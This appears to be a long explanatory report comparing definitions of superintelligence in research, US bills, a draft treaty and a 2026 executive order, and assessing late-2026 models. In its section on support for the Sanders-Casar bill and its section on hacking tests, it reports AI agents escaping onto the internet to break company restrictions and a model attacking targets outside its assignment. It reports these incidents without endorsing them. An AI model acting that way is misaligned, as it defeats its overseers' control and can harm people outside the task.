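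Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work, and the system has one year to beat them. An AI that thinks at 100 times human speed without breaks does about 438 working years in a year, so about 460 copies could match the experts' total in that time. If the problem were a single chain of reasoning that took one expert ten working years, one copy could finish it in about eight days.

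Genewein and colleagues let a collective count as one system, so a model no better than a human expert might meet their definition if its copies worked together well. But the copies would have to match the variety of ideas among 20,000 different people and outperform those people as a group on nearly every kind of task. Some tasks would also require experiments too slow to finish within a one-year deadline.

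A large group can perform worse than a single expert. In 1999 Kasparov won an online chess game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move. A machine that could beat that crowd might still have lost to Kasparov. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by using the best result that people could achieve as the standard, whether by one person or by a group of the ideal size.

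The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. If humans could use whatever existed at the time of the test, the threshold would keep moving. In the extreme case, the experts could invent a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever be shown to surpass them. With 2010 technology, they have computers, textbooks and the internet, but no modern language models, and ten years should not be enough to build a superintelligence. The history of AI gives some support for this. Between 2010 and 2020, the field got only as far as GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but was nowhere near superintelligent, even though researchers had newer chips for most of that time.

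The fixed date keeps the definition stable but makes it less relevant each year. In 2040, a system might easily beat the experts of 2010 yet lose to an ordinary company with good AI tools. Nobody can test a system against the experts of 2010 directly either, because today's experts cannot forget what they have learned since then. A tester could give the system a problem that experts solved during the 2010s and compare its answer with theirs, but a modern AI system has probably read the solution.

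### When people add nothing

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. A city deciding whether to allow self-driving cars needs to know whether they are safer than people driving with modern safety systems, since most of the drivers they would replace already have automatic braking or something similar. A historian who wants to know when machines overtook unaided human drivers needs to compare them with people driving without such systems.

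If the people being compared with a system may use it, they can always submit its answer, so the system can at best tie with them. Genewein and colleagues consider making this tie the threshold for superintelligence. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence".

Suppose a system scores 150 alone on some broad measure and 170 with human help, while the best unaided human team scores 100. The system is well ahead of unaided humans, but it fails because their help still improves its work. A later version that scores 300 alone and 301 with help would pass. Similarly, in chess, people working with computers could still beat the strongest programs playing alone in 2005, but a human partner adds little to a top program now.

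This definition needs no reference year, because people can use the best tools they have. Nobody has to decide how many standard deviations are enough, and an employer or a government could use the definition to find out whether human judgement still improves the result.

Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for setting aside the standard that humans can add nothing to an AI system's cognitive work. It is a higher bar than beating the experts of 2010, possibly much higher, because people might still improve the work of AI systems that were already far beyond any unaided group. They also think it encourages people to overlook that, even if humans could add no cognitive work in theory, humans would still have to use the system to produce things they find useful and worthwhile.

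The definition would need a rule for separating help from instructions. Suppose a machine is better than any wedding planner at budgets, menus and seating, but the couple know which relatives they would rather not invite. If their answer counts as a contribution, the machine plus the couple will always beat the machine alone, and no system will ever qualify. If it counts only as an instruction, the machine might pass, although the couple would still be needed.

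### All human expertise together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets an even higher bar in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), defining superintelligence as a system that far exceeds human capabilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise". At a minimum, he suggests imagining many AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memories and excellent coordination. Dealing with them, he writes, would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilization than talking to a different mind.

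Aguirre allows a system to be superior in generality, quality, speed or other measures. This loosens a definition that otherwise sounds stricter than Google DeepMind's. A system might qualify by producing what the world's experts could produce, only much faster.

He also reserves the label for systems above what he calls "full" AGI, which already performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Other writers would call some full AGI systems superintelligent. The example in the table is one copy of a system that is slightly better than the best human at every cognitive task and works at about human speed.

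| Scheme | What the system counts as |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Artificial superintelligence |
| AI Futures | An AI that dominates top human experts, if it is also cheap enough to run widely |
| Chalmers | AI+, but not AI++ |
| Genewein and colleagues | More than AGI, less than superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Full AGI |

A claim that superintelligence has arrived is therefore more informative if it specifies which humans the system has beaten, and by how much.

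The highest possible comparison group is all of humanity acting together. Bostrom uses something close to it to define AI superpowers. It is a sensible group for judging whether anyone could stop the system, but it gives odd results as a test of intelligence, because adding people helps far more with some tasks than with others. Eight billion people can make far more phone calls in an afternoon than any one person, but they would not write a better novel together than the best novelist could alone.

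The threshold also depends on whether "humanity" includes its machines. If it does, every rival AI system raises the threshold, and two equally capable systems might each fail to meet it because of the other, like the two countries with equally superhuman hackers.

### The person nobody is

A definition that requires a system to be "better than all humans" at every task compares it with a composite of the best person at each one, because the best mathematician, the best surgeon and the best diplomat are different people. Aguirre acknowledges that no human has the intelligence he calls full AGI, and that it resembles what large collections of top experts would have if combined.

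The same difference exists in athletics. When Kevin Mayer set the decathlon world record in 2018, he ran the 100 metres in 10.55 seconds, almost a second slower than Usain Bolt's world record. No athlete has been the best in the world at all ten events. It would be far harder for a machine to beat the world record in every event than to beat Mayer's total score.

"Outperforms all humans at most tasks" can mean that a system beats each person at most tasks, though not necessarily the same ones, or that it is better than everyone at most tasks. Suppose a system is at exactly the 99th percentile in each of 100 domains, and nobody is in the top 1 per cent in more than ten of them. The system beats each person in at least 90 domains, so it meets the first definition, but it isn't the best in any domain, so it fails the second. Morris and colleagues rate performance task by task and would call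 it a Virtuoso AGI, but someone who read only the phrase could reasonably call it superintelligent.

The composite is often the realistic comparison, even if it seems unfair, because people can consult different experts for different problems. A hospital can send a patient to a cardiologist for her heart and a surgeon for her knee, and society as a whole divides its work in the same way. If an AI system were very good at everything but best at nothing, there would still be a better person to ask about each problem.

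Beating the composite does not guarantee beating a team. Designing an aircraft takes specialists in engines, materials and electronics who notice when one person's solution creates a problem for another. A machine could be slightly better than each of them at their own work and still design a worse aircraft than they would together. A machine that is worse than each specialist could also design a better aircraft than the team, since one mind that knows every subject does not have to coordinate with others.

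### Tests that stop too low

A test can measure how far a system exceeds the best human only if it leaves room for scores above that person's. The AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues leaves no such room because it caps each ability at 10 points. Harder questions help for a while, but examiners have to know the answers, and they will eventually run out of questions they can mark with confidence.

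Morris and colleagues expect a superintelligence to have some abilities that humans lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any success at such a task outperforms every human, even if the machine understands only 1% of what an animal communicates. The rule from AI Futures gives no useful threshold here. If the best person and the median person both score zero, twice the gap between them is also zero, so a machine that barely works would count as vastly superhuman.

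The task list can change. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They think a system that passes most of it, including the new tasks, has earned its level for practical purposes, because any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter. Aguilera Briones sees a weakness in all definitions of AGI based on outperforming humans, because people can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after the fact. A company could drop the tasks its system fails, and a sceptic could keep adding tasks that people still do better. Agreeing beforehand on who may add tasks, and how, would make both harder.

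Some fields allow tests with no obvious ceiling. Game-playing systems can compete against each other even when no human can beat them, and a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. In these fields, examiners could see a large margin over human performance even if they could not have done the work themselves.

Superhuman performance is much harder to recognize where human opinion is the only measure. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. If the move had been advice on foreign policy, with no final score and no second attempt, experts might have rated it poorly and concluded that the machine was not yet as good as they were.

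## Definitions in bills, orders and public statements

When a law defines superintelligence, officials and courts have to decide whether a particular system meets the definition. In 2025 and 2026, members of the US Congress introduced bills that define the term in different ways, one of which includes prison sentences. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for everything they had called AI.

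### Three conditions at once

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them.

The first is autonomy, meaning that the AI must enable a device or software to work effectively for "long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. A chess engine does not qualify because its environment is a board and its only objective is to win. The bill does not say whether a long stretch means an afternoon or a year, and whether other systems qualify may depend on this.

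The second characteristic is breadth. The AI must allow a device or program to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in most domains or tasks. This is much weaker than the wording of the Future of Life Institute's petition. The bill requires only that the system match humans, not significantly outperform them, and only in "most" domains instead of essentially all. It also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with, or whether to count domains or tasks. If 600 of the 1,000 tasks on a list are office work, a system that is good only at office work matches people at most tasks but in very few domains.

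The third is the potential to change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make this easy to meet, since a developer could hardly prove that its system lacks the potential. But the clause ends by describing the result as "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". If that is a separate requirement, a company could admit that its system rewrites its own code but argue that the risk is ordinary.

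The bill requires a system to meet all three conditions, so one that surpassed every scientist but could not modify itself would not be a superintelligence. A system no better than an average professional could be one if it worked independently and could change itself to escape oversight. This is an odd use of the word "superintelligence", but it makes sense if the senators' main worry is losing control.

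The bill's definition also covers what the AI "can enable a device or software to" do, so a trained model that does nothing until someone connects it to tools could still qualify because of what it can do with them.

Very little in S. 2938 depends on this definition. Its obligations apply to developers of "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who didn't comply, or who deployed a system without complying, would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would also assess how close the tested systems were to superintelligence and suggest government responses, "including potential nationalization". A vague definition might make those assessments less useful, but no company would be fined because of it.

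### A ban with two definitions

Much more depends on the definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

Sanders and Casar's ban applies to any system that meets either of two tests. The first measures broad ability, as the all-areas standard does, but with a much lower threshold. The second, like the strategic standard, is about the power to overcome humanity. Their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, words both tests differently from their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation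 to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | "match or exceed" humans | "exceeds" humans |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Power over humanity | Can "plan and execute" its disempowerment | Can "destroy or disempower" it |
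| Threat to the US government | "overthrowing or undermining" | "overthrowing" |

Both are summaries, and a court would apply the bill's wording. But two news reports suggest that the sponsors dropped "match" before introducing the bill. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers AI that "surpasses" human cognitive abilities across most fields. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), uses "exceeds", although its version of the second test keeps "plan and execute".

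Because of the word "match", the September 3 wording would make human-level AGI illegal even if it were no better than people at anything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary described a product already on the market. The phrase "a broad range" lowers the threshold further, since 20 domains out of 100 might be a broad range but would not be "most" of them.

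Changing "match" to "exceed" excludes a system that only equals human performance from the ban, but it leaves unclear which people the system should be compared with. Suppose a system works exactly as well as the median professional in each of 100 occupations. The median adult has trained for at most one of them, so the system exceeds that person's performance in nearly all of them, and the ban applies. The same system only equals the median professional and is worse than the best one, so it is legal under either of those comparisons. Adding a sentence that names the comparison group would clarify the ban more than changing the verb did.

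### What "easily be modified" adds

The phrase "can easily be modified", which also appears in S. 2938, makes the law apply to what a system could readily become. Without it, a company could avoid a ban by leaving out one component, such as the planning software, and letting customers download it separately. The company could also train the system to refuse certain work, although anyone with a copy of the model might be able to undo this training.

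"Easily" is hard to apply because the difficulty of a change depends on who makes it. A laboratory might spend $1 million and a week on extra training that no ordinary customer could afford. Other changes need no training. For example, new instructions alone can change whether a model passes the car wash question. Running more copies might also count as a modification. If it does, a model that is harmless on one computer could be banned because its owner has a million other computers to run it on.

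The phrase also makes a developer responsible for changes that nobody has thought of yet. Users often find ways to get better work out of a model months after its release, so a model could be legal when its developer finishes training it and illegal a year later because somebody published a clever set of instructions.

### The power to disempower humanity

The second test does not require broad ability. A system that was very bad at law and poetry would still be illegal if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test can miss such a system because its abilities are uneven. The argument for an earlier alarm supports including the second test.

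The definition comes close to requiring a decisive strategic advantage, so whether the ban covers a system depends partly on how well the system's opponents defend themselves. An inspector can't let the system try to gain that advantage. The inspector has to test separate abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and judge how far they would get the system, and competent inspectors could easily disagree about that.

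The examples about the US government set a lower standard than the words they illustrate. Overthrowing one government would not disempower humanity, and "undermining" one might require only spreading enough convincing lies about an election. The later release removes "undermining", which makes the clause more consistent with its purpose.

The sponsors also want to ban some systems that have not reached either threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions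 of themselves without human input.

These characteristics are easier to test for than superintelligence because a system can show each one separately, and long before it could threaten humanity. But "deceive humans" could cover a very wide range of behavior unless the bill limits the phrase. Pluribus, a 2019 poker program, beat professional players partly by bluffing, and few people would want to ban it.

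The penalties make such questions urgent. Someone who recklessly breaks certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison, The Standard reports, and others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors propose the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Requiring recklessness helps, since it normally means the person knew of a serious risk and ignored it. It helps less when the dispute is over what "superintelligence" covers, because an engineer can know all of a system's test results and still not know whether it "exceeds human cognitive performance" in most domains.

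### Counting operations instead

Both bills avoid some of these difficulties by using a separate threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. In the Sanders-Casar bill, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations triggers a pause on development, while the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. A chatbot already released could apparently stay in use, but the rule, read literally, would stop its developer from retraining it, even to correct a fault.

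A developer can estimate training compute before starting. For the usual kind of language model, it is approximately

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

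It would fall under the pause but need only about an eighth of the compute that S. 2938 requires for an "advanced" system. Classifying it this way does not require judging whether it is good at law or can comfort a friend.

An inspector can also check the figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations and most of a year to reach 10²⁶. A project of that size is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

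Compute is a weak substitute for a definition because it measures what went into a system rather than what the system can do. A model trained to generate video might pass 10²⁵ operations without being able to plan anything, while a smaller model might stay below that threshold and be more dangerous, especially if it learned from a larger model's answers. Better methods also reduce the compute a given ability requires. If they cut it to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years.

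The Sanders-Casar bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. Requiring that approval gives elected politicians more control over the definition but makes it likely to fall behind the technology.

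A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, relies on compute even more heavily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would hardly ever need to apply that definition, because the draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar figure, and allows those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring.

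Countries that joined would also have to put any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The limit has some basis, because 16 such chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Since better methods could make a fixed limit ineffective, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. These restrictions are far more intrusive than either bill, but they show how a ban can work without anyone having to recognise a superintelligence, because the definition only explains the treaty's purpose and numerical limits determine what people may do.

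### Support, opposition and prospects

Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make their products more advanced when their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

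This is good evidence that present systems can escape control. It supports the pause and the list of precursor characteristics more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence, because those agents escaped without surpassing humans in most domains.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, the Los Angeles Times reports. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

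Critics object mainly to the scale of the bill and to the United States acting alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach". Others warn that slowing American development would weaken the country's competitiveness, and some in the industry oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements the aim of US policy, but the domestic pause would begin without them. Casar replies that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He also says the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

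Neither bill has become law. The last action on S. 2938 was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Senate version of the Sanders-Casar bill went to the same committee, and the House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a ban on "day 1" of the Democratic agenda. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

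### "Super Intelligence" as the federal name for AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents, as far as the law permits. The change does not apply to statutes or to existing regulations and contracts.

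According to the order, which appears in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the old name no longer fits because today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity. Trump's own explanation, which he gave to the United Nations, was that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". The Hindustan Times adds that the administration hoped to improve public opinion of the technology, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter rules for AI.

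For now, "super intelligence" in the order means the same thing as AI. The order uses the definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives set by people. The definition requires no particular level of ability, so a spam filter could meet it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, confirms that the order doesn't change the range of technologies covered by federal law, but warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs.

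The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. It is unclear whether he has done so. The order requires him to submit the proposal to the president but does not require anyone to publish it.

Kratsios has a difficult task because the definition must reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section. One of these, amplifying human ingenuity, is hard to test for, and even a simple tool such as a pencil arguably does it. He could keep the present broad definition under the new name or propose a narrower one for the most capable systems. If he narrowed it, agencies would need another name for spam filters, unless they kept calling them Super Intelligence even though they fell outside the statutory definition.

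The main objection to the order is that it deprives the field of a useful technical term. Common Dreams inferred from Trump's remarks that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning in the field. The two meanings were causing confusion even before he signed the order. Just after announcing that the word would replace "artificial intelligence", Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Casar answered that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Trump was talking about AI in general, while Casar was talking about the systems his bill would ban. They also disagree about those systems, since Trump opposes slowing AI development, but the exchange made that disagreement hard to see.

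The White House fact sheet on the order, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* reproduces in Russian, says that Trump cancelled the Biden administration's harmful measures on SI. A reader who knew only the usual meaning of SI would think that Biden had regulated superintelligence. If S. 2938 became law, the Department of Energy might have to report on how close "advanced SI systems" were to becoming "artificial superintelligence". Courts could interpret this wording because they apply a statute's own definitions, but the public would find it harder to follow.

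Companies do not have to use the new name. The White House unveiled an industry accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the order, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. NDTV Profit names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatories, but signing doesn't show that any of them has stopped saying "AI" in its products and research. Companies such as Microsoft already used "superintelligence" for systems they considered exceptionally capable, and they have a commercial reason to keep the word for those, because it would lose its value in advertising if it also applied to every spam filter.

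### Three systems under each text

The first system in this comparison is a chess engine that beats every human but can do nothing else. The second is a typical chatbot of 2026, which answers questions on almost any subject but is better at some tasks than others. The third is a general system that exactly matches a competent professional in every domain, runs as a single copy and cannot modify itself.

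| Text | Chess engine | Chatbot | Human-level general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No | Doubtful | No |
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September | No | Depends on which humans | Depends on which humans |
| Draft treaty | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot is the hardest to classify. Under S. 2938, its developer's lawyers could contest all three characteristics, and winning on any one would exclude it from the definition. The September 3 wording would be much harder to avoid, since reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge could well be "a broad range". A court might also find that the chatbot exceeds humans in most domains if it used the average adult for comparison, but probably not if it used experts. Under the pause, the department would only have to determine whether the chatbot's training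 took 10²⁵ operations.

The September 3 summary would have made the general system illegal, even though it is not superhuman at anything. The system falls outside the definition in S. 2938 only because it cannot modify itself, and it could qualify if it had that ability. The number of copies might also change the result, because a million copies running at 100 times human speed might be able to disempower humanity. The strategic clause would then apply to the copies together, even though each was no more capable than before.

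None of the bills would affect the chess engine, and training it would have taken far too little compute to reach any of the thresholds. Under the executive order, however, it is probably Super Intelligence, because it makes decisions in a virtual environment for an objective that people have set. The same reading would include Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997.

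## What each definition says about the AI systems of late 2026

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are harder to classify than the typical chatbot in that comparison. One of them has solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, but most of its attempts at such problems fail.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 ranked first, with a score of 65, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

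Their abilities are still uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon, another November release, got the best result on a test of factual reliability that takes off points for wrong answers, but it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on its test of professional work but calls it bad at software engineering.

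Outsiders have had longer to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so most of the evidence below concerns that model.

### Known answers and open problems

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose authors know the answers. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the new score to 98 and calls the test saturated, meaning it no longer leaves room to measure improvement.

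Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most significant and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

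In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The score of 2 out of 68 is far below 97.6 per cent, and it shows that the model usually fails when given an important open problem. It isn't evidence that the model is worse than people. No mathematician had solved any of these problems, and few would expect to solve one in 72 hours, so a human expert with the same deadline would probably score zero.

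The requirement to use Lean also lowers the score. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep result that the original proof only cited. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while formalising it.

The number of attempts also matters. Epoch AI ran more attempts with larger budgets and different software, and Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one of three attempts each, so it would usually fail those two if given a single attempt. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the official run.

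By 29 October the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which published more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions do not count towards any model's score because they did not follow the test's limits on time and money. They are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the system is but good evidence of what it can sometimes do.

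OpenAI's earlier announcements have the same weakness. In August it presented Astra's solutions to ten open problems, with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and that none of the ten solutions had been peer-reviewed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and did not disclose how many, so Astra's success rate is unknown.

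In November an even larger claim appeared, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be the clearest example yet of a machine succeeding where the whole profession had failed, though in only one domain.

### Two scores for the same games

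ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that runs the model during a test) and 99.9 per cent with another.

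ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. In this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

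| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with the adapter and reasoning switched off beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects a comparison that The Next Web and many other outlets had published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol got that score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Sol, the older model, had also benefited from the same changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official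 harness, but Sol completed all six levels in OpenAI's.

Which score to use depends on whether the system includes the model's memory features. The lower score, measured without them, is fairer for comparing models. The higher score seems more relevant to whether superintelligence exists, because a customer or an attacker would use the model with those features on, and a person taking the test can also remember what she was thinking a minute ago.

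ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize did not compare Astra with the fastest players or with professional game designers. It cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

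### Research, persuasion and hacking

Three of the abilities on Carlsmith's list have had more direct tests, with mixed results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The test covered only two papers, both models are older than Astra, and researchers may judge another approach to their own question harshly. Still, it is one of the few tests in which outsiders asked for a whole piece of research rather than an answer to a set problem.

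OpenAI's own figures also show that people do part of the work. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

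OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be more independent. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates it "High" for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released with that rating, according to thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules describe this level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is a considerable ability, but well short of the superhuman AI researcher that AI Futures describes.

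The results on persuasion are more striking because the AI systems were compared with experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are better evidence of influence than a change in what people say they believe. The paper is a preprint, and persuading one person at a time differs from running a political campaign, where opponents respond and supporters can lose interest.

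The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. These results are evidence of both skill and poor control.

Other results concern skill alone. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Few human teams could match those numbers. Defenders can use the same tools to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

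### Seven verdicts

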